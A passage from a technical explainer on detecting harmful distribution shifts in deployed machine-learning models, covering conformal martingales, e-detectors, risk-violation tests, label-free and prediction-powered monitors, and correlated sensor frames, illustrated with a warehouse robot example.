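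A new universal portfolio starts at every run, using a share of the initial wealth held in cash until then. The shares sum to 1, so the PFA limit is α for any calibration set within the band, the same limit as for Shaer and colleagues. The portfolio that starts at run 2,001 receives about 1/167,000 of the wealth, so it must grow about 3.3-million-fold to reach the threshold of 20. For an ARL requirement, the engineers could instead give each new portfolio a full unit of wealth, which would make the total an e-detector for any calibration set within the band. A portfolio would then have to grow only 10,000-fold, whenever the change came.

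In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of the original band method rose from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. For the later shift, the restarting portfolio detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the original method needed 245. On ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the original method. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected delay, but only its logarithmic growth is useful, because the bound is about 16,000 observations for the one-standard-deviation shift after 4,000.

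For a warehouse with 999 calibration runs, restarting bets probably matters more than using exact odds. After about 4,000 observations, the restarting portfolio detected a shift of one standard deviation faster than Kuang and Xia's method detected a shift of two. With a few dozen calibration runs, the band is too wide, so the exact odds are the better choice. Engineers could also combine the two. The exact odds are fair given all earlier ranks, so a new bet can start at any run.

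### How calibration size limits detection

A longer wait cannot always make up for a small calibration set. Kuang and Xia prove this by comparing two situations.

1. In the first, the n calibration points come from P and all later data come from Q, so there is a change to detect.
2. In the second, both the calibration points and the later data come from Q, so any alarm is false. A monitor that is valid for every distribution must keep the probability of an alarm at or below α here too.
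3. The later data have the same distribution in both situations. Only the n calibration points can help the monitor tell them apart.
4. The probability of detection in the first situation therefore can't exceed the power of the best test, at level α, that decides from n points alone whether they came from P or from Q.

This limit holds even if the later data reveal Q perfectly, because they provide no more information about P. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 whose means differ by μ, the best test uses the average of the n points, and the ceiling is

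Φ(√n |μ| − z)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z = 1.645 for α = 5%. With n = 20 and μ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 2.236 − 1.645 = 0.591, and the ceiling is 72%. No distribution-free monitor can detect this change with a higher probability, however long it runs.

With 999 calibration points, the ceiling is practically 100% for μ = 0.5 but 47% for μ = 0.05. If the monitor only counts how often the error exceeds a preset limit, the ceiling for a rise in that frequency from 5% to 7% is about 84%. Unchanged runs before the changepoint raise the ceiling because they add observations from P. With 20 calibration points and 80 unchanged runs, the ceiling for μ = 0.5 is above 99.9%. A change in the first days of operation is therefore the hardest to detect.

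The ceiling concerns the PFA, since a monitor with a finite ARL always raises an alarm eventually. A similar limit applies to how quickly such a monitor detects a shift. An e-detector with an ARL of 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 500 runs. By the same argument, with only 20 calibration points, it has at most a 72% chance of detecting an immediate shift of 0.5 within 500 runs.

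Kuang and Xia conclude that no change can be detected with a probability above 5% if the requirement is even stricter and the PFA must be at most 5% for every calibration set, not just on average. For any given set, the old distribution could have been almost identical to Q, with a tiny extra probability on exactly the values in that set. Data from Q would then be practically the same as unchanged data, so the monitor must raise no alarm with a probability of at least 95%, whatever Q is. The band method avoids this limit because its guarantee excludes up to a share δ of the calibration sets.

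### Choosing the score

The choice of score affects the detection delay but not validity. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the KL divergence between the old and new scores never exceeds the divergence between the old and new raw data. The two are equal only if the score determines the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), which nobody knows in advance.

Suppose the new lamps raise the robot's share of dim runs from 10% to 50%, as in the earlier covariate shift example. A score that records only whether a run is dim has a KL divergence of 0.51, so the first-order delay for an ARL of 10,000 is 18 runs, compared with 131 when monitoring violations. If a technician instead fits a longer lens that leaves the brightness unchanged, this score's divergence is zero, and the monitor would never detect the change even if the robot misjudged every distance.

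The betting function can hide a change in the same way. Kuang and Xia simulated data whose standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 while the mean stayed the same. High and low ranks became more common by the same amount, so the average rank did not change. A bet on the average rank detected almost none of these changes within 1,000 observations. A bet on the distance from the middle rank, |2p − 1|, detected nearly all of them, as did an equal mixture of the two bets.

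The score also determines which changes cause an alarm. In the wine experiments, the median delay was 70 red wines with the random forest's signed prediction error as the score, and 222 with the absolute error. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, did not use the ratings. It measured only how far a wine's chemical properties were from those of the nearest wine in the training data, so it would also raise an alarm about unfamiliar wines whose ratings the model predicts well. A score based on prediction errors does not raise an alarm in that case, but it requires the true rating of every wine.

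## Watching the violation rate instead of the inputs

The operators need to know whether the robot now exceeds its error bound too often, which a monitor of the camera images doesn't measure. Such a monitor can raise an alarm over new lamps that cause no additional violations, and it can miss a rise in violations if the images look the same.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises a model's average loss by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and benign otherwise. In one of their benign examples, two classes of points lie far apart, and the share of points in one class falls from 70% to 30%. A test of the inputs would soon raise an alarm because most points now lie on the other side of the plane, but a classifier that separates the classes well still makes very few mistakes.

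Card fraud illustrates the opposite problem. Once fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, the transactions look the same as before, but the model's fraud scores become less informative. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated this type of change with 590,540 online transactions by relabelling a growing share of the fraudulent ones as legitimate and leaving all other columns alone. Monitors of the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty gave exactly the same readings as on unaltered data, because none of them uses the labels. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, any test based only on the inputs is as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before.

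A monitor that tests for any change at all can miss harmful shifts or fail to distinguish them from harmless ones, even if its score includes the outcomes. The conformal martingales of the previous section can rank prediction errors, yet they often missed an abrupt harmful shift in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations. The simulations also included slow drift, in which the share of one class rose by 5 percentage points every 75 observations. The martingales behaved similarly whether the share rose from 10% to 45%, which did little harm to the classifier, or from 50% to 85%, which made it much less accurate. They consistently detected drift only when it came in larger steps, of 20 points every 150 observations.

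### Comparing the new violation rate with the old one

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the loss itself. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, and its average is called the risk. For the robot, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe run, so the risk is the violation rate.

1. Before deployment, use labelled runs to compute an upper bound U on the source risk, which is the risk under the old conditions. The bound may fail with probability δ_S.
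2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk that needs no response.
3. After each new run, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk, the average risk over all runs since deployment. The probability that any of these lower bounds is ever too high must be at most δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If the running risk has never exceeded the source risk by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if U is below the source risk or some L_t is above the running risk. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T.

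The lower bounds in step 3 form a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold together with a stated probability. One way to compute it is to imagine a gambler for each candidate rate m who bets that the true rate is higher than m. Once a gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ_T, the monitor rules out that m, and the lower bound is the smallest rate not yet ruled out. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler betting against the true rate ever reaches this wealth is at most δ_T.

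Suppose that δ_T is 1% and that 15% of the new runs are violations. The lower bound is about 6.4% after 100 runs and about 10% after 400, assuming the best bet size is known in advance.

The upper bound U matters just as much. The first-order delays below, in runs, use the two 99% bounds computed earlier for 50 violations in 999 test runs. They assume that the lamps change on the first day of operation and that the PFA is at most 2%.

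| Upper bound on the old rate | No tolerance | Tolerance of 2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (Clopper–Pearson) | 120 | 240 |
| 9.8% (Hoeffding) | 340 | 1,000 |

In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, too, bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses were much tighter than Hoeffding's and made detection faster. The test based on betting bounds was the most powerful.

They then tried the monitor on images. They gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits corrupted ones in batches of 50, and the monitor tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Over 50 repetitions, the only corruption that consistently raised an alarm was translation, which moves the digit within the image and is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to a human eye. The result was the same with five retrained networks.

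A second experiment resembles the robot's error bound more closely. The model gave a set of possible labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, calibrated to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. The experiment added three levels of artificial fog, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate enough to trigger an alarm. A monitor of the images themselves might have reacted to all three levels.

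### The weakness of a running average

The running risk is slow to reflect a late change. Suppose the lamps change after 2,000 runs at a violation rate of 5%, and the rate rises to 15%. Even if the engineers knew the running risk exactly, it would take another 470 runs to rise above 6.9%, and the robot would commit about 70 violations during those runs. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would raise the threshold to 8.9%, and the running risk would take about 1,300 runs to pass it.

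Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the remedy used by e-detectors, which start a new test at every run and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the ARL is at least 1/δ. For the warehouse's ARL of 10,000 runs and an upper bound U of 6.9% on the old rate, the first-order delay is about 235 runs, compared with 131 when the old rate is known to be 5%. But all the tests use the same U, so restarting does not prevent frequent false alarms if U is too low.

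The betting bound described above assumes that all runs have the same violation rate. For drifting data, where the rate can vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which tracks the running average of the rates and adapts its width to the observed variance. They tested it by raising the share of one class from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points, each lasting 200 observations. The monitor consistently detected the harmful increase.

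### Testing a fixed limit at every run

The operators may care more about whether the violation rate exceeds the promised 5% than about whether it has risen. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test whether the expected loss exceeds a fixed limit. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything observed so far, stays at or below the limit at every step. For the robot, the wealth factor is the earlier bet on violations, 1 + λ(X − 0.05), and Ville's inequality again gives the PFA guarantee.

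The test makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and the runs need not be independent. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the monitor must receive the true outcome after each decision. The test doesn't need an estimate of the violation rate before the shift. If an unlucky calibration gave the robot a violation rate of 6.4% from the start, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm, after roughly 2,400 runs for a PFA of 1%. The alarm is correct even though nothing has changed, because the robot's violation rate exceeds the limit.

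A limit on every run is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose half of the runs are in daylight, with a violation rate of 1%, and half are at dusk, with a rate of 9%. The average is 5%, so a monitor that checks the running risk against a 5% limit should not raise an alarm. A gambler who bets only at dusk can still profit, so an alarm would be justified under the null hypothesis of Timans and colleagues, which limits the risk of every run. Engineers have to decide which limit they are promising.

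To choose the bet size, the monitor uses the mean μ and variance σ² of earlier losses. With a limit of c, it sets

λ = (μ − c)/(σ² + (μ − c)²)

and places no bet if μ is below c. It also caps λ at 1/(2c). This rule approximates the bet with the fastest growth and is cheap to compute. For the robot, it gives λ = 0.73 once the estimates have settled at the new rate of 15%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.047 per run, about two-thirds of the 0.070 that the best bet achieves.

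The monitor can also test several decision thresholds at once. The warehouse could test error bounds of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, each with its own gambler, and discard a bound when its gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. If no bound remains, the estimator needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each bound separately, so it does not cover a robot that keeps switching to whichever bound currently looks best.

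Timans and colleagues compared this test with several alternatives in experiments that set both the limit and the PFA at 10%. One experiment used satellite photographs of buildings and land, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years of data and monitored over the next five. Another used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. An alarm based on the observed average loss came early but was often false. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays.

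The delay bound in the paper grows in proportion to the time before the change, because the gambler can lose wealth while the limit still holds. Using only a sliding window of recent observations shortens the delay but, according to the paper, makes false alarms more likely. If the wealth itself covers only the window, Ville's inequality no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm (PFA), because each window is in effect a new test.

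### Task-driven detection for robots

Alec Farid, Sushant Veer and Anirudha Majumdar apply the same idea to whole robot tasks in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021). They train a control policy with PAC-Bayes theory, which gives an upper bound on the policy's expected cost in environments like those used for training. The cost measures failure at the task, such as dropping an object or hitting an obstacle. If the robot's average cost in new environments exceeds the bound by more than chance would explain, they conclude that the new environments come from a different distribution.

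In tests of the method, both in simulation and on hardware, a robot arm had to grasp objects with unfamiliar shapes or in unfamiliar positions, and a drone had to avoid obstacles in wind and at varying obstacle densities. The detector identified changes that impaired performance within a handful of trials.

Detection is this fast only when the change is large. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the average cost of n trials exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value is at most exp(−2nτ²). If a robot with a cost bound of 10% begins to fail 80% of the time, τ is about 0.7, and four trials are enough for a p-value below 5%. For the warehouse robot, whose violation rate rises from 5% to 15%, τ is 0.1, and reaching the same threshold takes 150 runs. The inequality applies only if the number of trials is fixed in advance, so a monitor that checks after every trial needs one of the sequential tests instead.

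### Predicting errors when labels are missing

All of these monitors need the true outcome. A grasping robot can detect whether it has dropped an object, but the warehouse robot needs a separate measurement of the true distance. If measurements arrive a week late, the monitor can still process them in batches, but the robot makes another 700 runs in the meantime. At the new violation rate, about 105 of those runs are violations.

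*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model, which is trained to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. The estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they separate most large errors from small ones.

1. On labelled data, choose a level above which an error counts as large, and a level of predicted error above which the monitor flags an input.
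2. Choose the two levels so that they catch as many large errors as possible while fewer than 20% of the flags are wrong.
3. During operation, count the flagged inputs.
4. Subtract the share of wrongly flagged inputs in the labelled data, and a margin for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the share of large errors.
5. Raise an alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the old share plus a tolerance.

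In place of labels, step 4 relies on the assumption that the average share of inputs flagged despite having small errors does not rise above its level in the labelled data. Suppose the monitor at first flags 5% of the robot's runs, and four out of five flags are correct. It misses violations in another 1% of runs, so the violation rate is 5%. If the new lamps raise the flagged share to 15% and the flags remain as accurate, wrong flags rise from 1% to 3% of runs and the true violation rate becomes 13%. The monitor still subtracts only 1% for wrong flags, so before the sampling margin it estimates a rate of at least 14%. The assumption can therefore fail even when the error predictor's precision has not changed.

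Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested, although in the other half the excess was often below one percentage point. The method still worked fairly well on four tabular datasets, even though its error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. It detected 83% of the shifts that the same monitor detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler approach, averaging the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

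On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler approach. False alarms made up 1.9% of the method's alarms.

The assumption protects only against false alarms. After the technician fits a longer lens, the error predictor may keep flagging the same share of images while the robot misjudges every distance. Wrong flags become rarer, so the assumption and the false-alarm guarantee both hold, but the monitor misses the failure.

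### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Engineers can also estimate the effect of the lamps without measuring new distances, by reweighting their old labelled data to match the new conditions. If the share of dim runs has risen from 10% to 50%, they can give each dim calibration run five times its former weight and each bright run five-ninths. The earlier violation rates were 27.5% in dim light and 2.5% in bright light, so the weighted rate is 15%.

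This calculation is correct only if the warehouse itself has become darker. If a software fault darkens the images instead, the runs that now look dim are mostly easy ones, taken in good light. The engineers should then darken the stored calibration images in the same way and run the distance estimator on them again. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that confusing the two causes can make an estimate worse than assuming that nothing has changed. The paper's model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. The table gives the average error in the model's estimated F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1.

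| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight old customers | Alter the inputs, keep the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded their activity as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The proposed method reproduces both kinds of change. It first applies the known data faults to the labelled data, then reweights the result using only variables that the faults did not affect. In tests on the same customer data with artificially missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 points for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 points for assuming no change. The combined method usually had the smallest error, but assuming no change did better on one measure of loan-default predictions.

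In place of new labels, the method relies on assumptions. The engineers must have identified the relevant faults, and the remaining inputs and the outcomes must be distributed as before among cases with the same values of the variables used for weighting. The old data must also contain enough cases of every kind that occurs now. If the labelled data include no runs in near darkness, weighting cannot show how the robot performs there. The method also produces an estimate but does not limit false alarms, so an alarm based on it has no guaranteed ARL or PFA.

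Leest and colleagues describe a failure in a simulated twelve-week deployment where labels arrived after 37 days. In the eighth week, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The artificial faults were not responsible, and they could not establish the cause. The method would fail in the same way with the longer lens, because the old labelled images show the relation between image and distance under the old lens.

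### Measuring a few runs

Even a small number of new measurements can reveal a change that does not affect the inputs. If the engineers measure the true distances in 10 of the robot's 100 daily runs, they can apply any of the earlier monitors to those 10. The first-order delay of 131 measured runs is then 13 days, during which the robot commits nearly 200 violations.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use model predictions to extract more information from the unmeasured runs. Let V be the violation rate among the measured runs, G_m the share of measured runs that a model predicts to be violations, and G_u the same share among the unmeasured runs. The estimated violation rate is

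V + η(G_u − G_m)

where η sets how much weight the predictions receive. Suppose 20% of the measured runs are violations, the model predicts 10% for those runs, and it predicts 8% for the unmeasured runs. With η = 1, the estimate is 18%. The predictions suggest that the measured runs happened to be slightly harder than the others, so the estimate is lower than 20%.

A poor model does not bias the estimate, because G_u and G_m have the same expected value if both groups of runs come from the same distribution. The monitor chooses η from earlier data to minimize the estimate's variance. The best η reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where n and N are the numbers of measured and unmeasured runs and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true violations. For 10 measured runs, 90 unmeasured runs and a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 44%. If the correlation is zero, the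 best η is zero and the monitor uses only the measurements.

Zhang and colleagues then compare a lower and an upper bound, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. They tested the monitor on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The risk exceeded the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When they monitored a language model's answers, using predictions also brought the alarm forward by about 30 steps.

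This method needs at least one labelled case from the current conditions at every step, and the labelled cases must be representative. If the engineers measure distances only in bright aisles because the work is easier there, they will find a violation rate of 2.5%. A model that never predicts a violation adds no correction, so the estimate remains at 2.5% while the true rate is 15%. The engineers should therefore randomly select which runs to measure.

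## Correlated data from control loops

So far, each observation has mostly been a whole run. Engineers would often rather monitor every camera frame, because they could then detect a problem during a run. Suppose the warehouse robot records 20 frames per second and a run lasts 50 seconds, or 1,000 frames. A frame counts as a violation if its distance error exceeds a separate, tighter limit, which happens in 5% of frames under the old lamps.

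Successive frames show almost the same scene, so their errors are similar. If the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 and fades geometrically, the correlation between frames 50 apart is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of observations has the same correlation, because a reordering can put any two side by side. The frames are therefore not exchangeable, even if nothing in the warehouse ever changes.

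The controller adds to the dependence between inputs, because each input depends on the system's own earlier outputs. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a simulated car whose neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead. A controller uses the estimate to set the brakes. If the network overestimates the distance, the car brakes too late, and the next image shows the stopped car closer than it would otherwise have been.

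### How much information the frames carry

When the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ and fades geometrically, the variance of the mean of n observations is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one observation. For ρ = 0.9 the last factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so 1,000 frames determine the mean only as well as 53 independent ones. Statisticians call 53 the effective sample size. A run contains 50 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the frames are independent and about 30 if they are correlated. A run with 110 violations would be almost impossible in the first case, but it is unremarkable in the second.

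Whole runs can also be correlated, for instance when runs on the same day share the same sunlight. Suppose the engineers collected their 999 calibration runs over ten days, about 100 per day, and two runs from the same day have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of about 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the calibration set carries about as much information as 92 independent runs.

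### False alarms from monitors built for independent data

A small model shows what correlation does to the CUSUM procedure. In this model, the probability of a violation is 0.5% after a safe frame and 90.5% after a violation. The long-run violation rate is still 5%, but the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9, so violations come in bursts that last 10.5 frames on average. A new burst begins about every 210 frames.

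The CUSUM total rises by 1.10 with each violation, so nine in a row lift it from zero past the threshold of 9.21. About 45% of bursts last that long. The first false alarm therefore comes after roughly 450 frames, or 22 seconds, compared with about 300,000 frames if the frames were independent. The betting test fails for the same reason. After a violation, the next factor is 3.0 with probability 90.5%, so it averages 2.8 and the bet strongly favours the gambler.

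Engineers who can simulate correlated data may simply raise the threshold. For an ARL of 10 million frames (10,000 runs), the threshold would have to rise from about 13 to roughly 210, and the alarm would come correspondingly later. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) found a similar delay for a factory chart that monitors the ratio of two measurements. In one setting, with the ARL fixed at 200, detecting a 5% change took about 14 samples at a correlation of 0.1 and 68 at a correlation of 0.7.

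Conformal martingales are affected as badly. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied monitors for models that forecast a time series 96 steps ahead. The monitor's score combines the errors at all 96 steps, so successive scores share 95 of their 96 errors. To isolate the effect of this overlap, they simulated 60 streams of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed, and ran a martingale with a nominal PFA of 5%. It raised a false alarm on 2 or 3 of the 60 streams when every score used fresh errors, and on 58 or 59 when the scores overlapped. The exact counts depended on the random numbers used to break ties.

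*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), an earlier study of the same system, used five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. The martingale raised an alarm in all 135 test runs on unaltered data, and so did the CUSUM and SR e-detectors that replaced it. With a threshold of 10,000, the SR e-detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when chance would explain at most about five. Some of these alarms may reflect genuine changes, since nobody knows whether the weather or the traffic stayed the same. The simulation with overlapping scores doesn't have this ambiguity.

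### One observation per run

The safest remedy is to reduce each run to a single observation, as in the running example so far. The frames within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, take one random image from each episode, such as one trip of an aircraft along a runway. They pair it with an old image, and a neural network guesses which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the guess has a 50% chance of being right, however good the network is. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one. After each guess, the network also trains on the new image, so it can learn to recognise a change it has never seen.

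The test used a flight simulator, in which an aircraft steered by camera along a runway as day turned to night. With the probability of a false alarm limited to 1%, the alarm came after 14.5 episodes on average over 100 trials. The fastest possible alarm takes 13 episodes, because the wealth takes that long to reach 100 even if every guess is correct. A conformal martingale based on the distance to the nearest earlier image took 161 episodes and missed the change in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a change, the new method raised two false alarms.

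In a hardware test, a robot floating on a granite table had to steer towards a docking target, and the experimenters added a white strip to the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Two versions of the conformal martingale raised no alarm before that failure.

The guarantee requires that episodes be exchangeable and that each guess have a 50% chance of being correct given all earlier guesses. The second condition fails if the monitor reuses the old images, for the reason Kuang and Xia give for reused calibration scores. The method discards about 29 of every 30 images and can't react within an episode.

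A better summary of the run can recover much of the lost information. The warehouse monitor could record the share of frames in violation, which varies by about 3 percentage points from run to run under the old lamps, so a rise from 5% to 15% would stand out within a few runs. The monitor would still have to wait for the end of each run.

### One short clip per run

If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, or a car skids, each frame may look normal even though the sequence does not. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests clips of 16 frames. A network learns to recognise whether a clip of normal driving has been reversed, shuffled or sped up, and its error on a new clip is the score. To keep the calibration scores independent, the method draws only one clip from each calibration drive.

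With 13 calibration drives, a single p-value can't fall below 1/14, or about 7%. The method therefore applies 20 randomly chosen alterations to each clip, computes a p-value for each alteration and combines the p-values with Fisher's formula, which assumes they are independent. But all 20 p-values come from the same clip, so an unusual but harmless clip may lower them all. In the extreme case where all 20 equal 0.2, Fisher's formula gives a combined p-value below 1%, although one normal clip in five would be at least this unusual.

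The proof covers the false-alarm probability for a single clip. Kaur and colleagues state that a guarantee for a sequence of clips would require a new calibration set for every clip, which is too slow in real time, so they reuse one fixed set. In a test with five p-values per clip, the average false-alarm rate matched the nominal level.

The detector was tested on 27 simulated drives that began in clear weather and gradually became rainy, foggy, snowy or dark. Its average delay was at most 1.4 clips for every condition, while an earlier detector based on apparent motion between frames took 85 clips to detect darkness. These delays apply at a threshold that also flags 5% of normal clips, which would average one false flag per second for a robot that checks 20 new clips per second.

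### Thinning and short windows

If the monitor keeps only every 44th frame, the correlation between neighbouring observations falls below 0.01, and methods for independent data become approximately valid. However, this leaves only 23 of the 1,000 frames in a run, although the full run carries as much information as 53 independent frames.

In the simulation by Han and colleagues, scores 96 steps apart share no errors, so keeping every 96th score restores the guarantee exactly. Dependence in real data may last longer. On the five public streams, a monitor that used every 96th score still raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 unaltered runs, depending on how quickly the true values arrived, compared with about two expected at the nominal 5% rate. When they introduced a lasting change, the same monitor detected it in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 or 501 steps.

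Cai and Koutsoukos found that a martingale computed from successive images keeps rising even when the images are normal, so they limited it to a short sliding window. They assume that frames taken within a fraction of a second of each other differ only by random noise and are therefore exchangeable. They therefore count each correlated frame as new evidence, and they acknowledge that the resulting p-values may not be independent.

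Their other approach generates several reconstructions of each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and redraws it with random variations. Each reconstruction gives a p-value, but the p-values all come from the same original image, so they aren't independent evidence either. In one normal episode, the network redrew a speed-limit sign badly, which kept the p-values small until the car had passed the sign.

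Both versions worked well in the braking simulation. Of 200 episodes, 108 had normal weather and 92 had heavier rain than the training data. With a window of ten frames and the higher of two thresholds, the sliding-window version detected all 92 changes after an average of 17.8 frames (less than a second) and raised no false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, so this result doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Even if the 108 normal episodes were a fair sample, the result would be compatible with a false alarm in 2.7% of episodes, while the warehouse accepts one in 10,000 runs.

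### Monitoring what a model cannot predict

A monitor can also subtract the predictable part of each observation and test the remainder, called the residual. For example, if the robot's error x_t at frame t is 0.9 times the previous error plus independent noise, the residuals x_t − 0.9x_{t−1} are independent.

Suppose the new lamps raise the average error by one standard deviation. The first residual after the change rises by the full amount, or 2.3 residual standard deviations, because its prediction uses an error from before the change. From the second frame on, the shift in the residuals is a tenth as large, since the prediction already includes most of it. Each later frame provides one nineteenth of the evidence that an independent frame would, consistent with the effective sample size.

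The same idea works for systems that predict a whole probability distribution. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) monitors a robot localiser by computing the percentile at which the true position falls in the predicted distribution. If every prediction is correct given the past, these percentiles are uniform and independent, even though the positions are highly correlated. Valentin concedes that independence is only approximate for sequential data, but argues that the remaining dependence is usually too weak to matter.

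Han and colleagues give reasons to check this for each system. They kept three large forecasting models fixed and monitored their residuals, and the martingale still raised an alarm in all 45 runs on the public streams. A model that is still learning can cause false alarms. In simulated data with independent noise, the martingale raised a false alarm in all 60 runs while the model was gradually learning the size of the noise, but in only one run when that estimate was fixed. A longer warm-up period before monitoring eliminated the false alarms in this simulation.

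### Betting on transitions

The earlier bets on violations require only a limit on the probability of a violation given the past, not independence. But for the robot's frames, that limit would have to be 90.5%, because one violation is usually followed by another. A bet against such a high limit would miss a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 15%.

The monitor can instead bet only after safe frames, when the probability of a violation is at most 0.5%. It then tests whether bursts begin more often than before. This bet won't detect bursts that last longer but don't begin more often, so a complete monitor needs a second bet after violations.

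If the engineers know the transition probabilities before and after the change, they can use both sets in a CUSUM, as *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) does in an experiment with a two-state Markov chain, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The likelihood ratio for each frame is the new probability of the transition that just occurred divided by the old probability.

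If the new lamps raise the violation rate to 15% by making bursts more frequent but not longer, the probability that a violation follows a safe frame rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. Each frame then adds an average of 0.0073 to the evidence, about a tenth of the 0.070 that an independent frame would add. The table gives approximate first-order delays for an ARL of 10 million frames.

| Monitor | Delay in frames |
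|---|---|
| Ordinary CUSUM if frames were independent | 230 |
| CUSUM on transitions | 2,200 |
| Ordinary CUSUM with a raised threshold | 3,000 |
| Ordinary CUSUM on every 44th frame | 7,700 |

Modelling the transitions is the fastest valid option here, with a delay of little more than two runs, but that figure depends on the chain being a correct model. If one dim aisle raises the violation rate for 200 frames at a time, the latest frame doesn't contain all the relevant history, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

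### Detectors for unknown transition probabilities

In practice the engineers know neither set of transition probabilities. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that only requires these probabilities to stay the same until the change. The e-detectors described earlier need one set of distributions that count as normal and another that count as changed. A non-partitioned e-detector uses a single set, and any distribution in it may describe the data before or after the change.

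In a two-state chain, p is the probability of a violation after a safe frame, and q is the probability of a violation after another violation.

1. For every candidate pair (p, q), start a new bet at each frame.
2. From the frames since a bet started, estimate both probabilities. After m frames of one type, of which k led to a violation, the estimate is (k + ½)/(m + 1).
3. Multiply the bet by the probability that this estimate gave to the latest transition, divided by the probability that the candidate pair gave to it.
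4. Add up the bets for each candidate pair, and take the smallest sum over all pairs.
5. Raise an alarm when this smallest sum reaches the required ARL.

The paper also keeps half of each bet's money in cash, which simplifies the proof of the expected delay.

If nothing has changed, one of the candidate pairs is the true one. Its bets are fair, so their sum is an e-detector, and the smallest sum across all pairs can't exceed it. The ARL guarantee therefore holds without assuming that frames are independent. After a change, no single pair fits all the data. Bets that began at the changepoint give evidence against pairs close to the old probabilities, and bets that began long before it give evidence against pairs close to the new ones.

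Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay approaches ln(ARL)/I if the change comes after many more than ln(ARL) frames. Here I is the average evidence per frame, which is 0.0073 for the robot:

I = π₀ × KL(p₁‖p₀) + π₁ × KL(q₁‖q₀)

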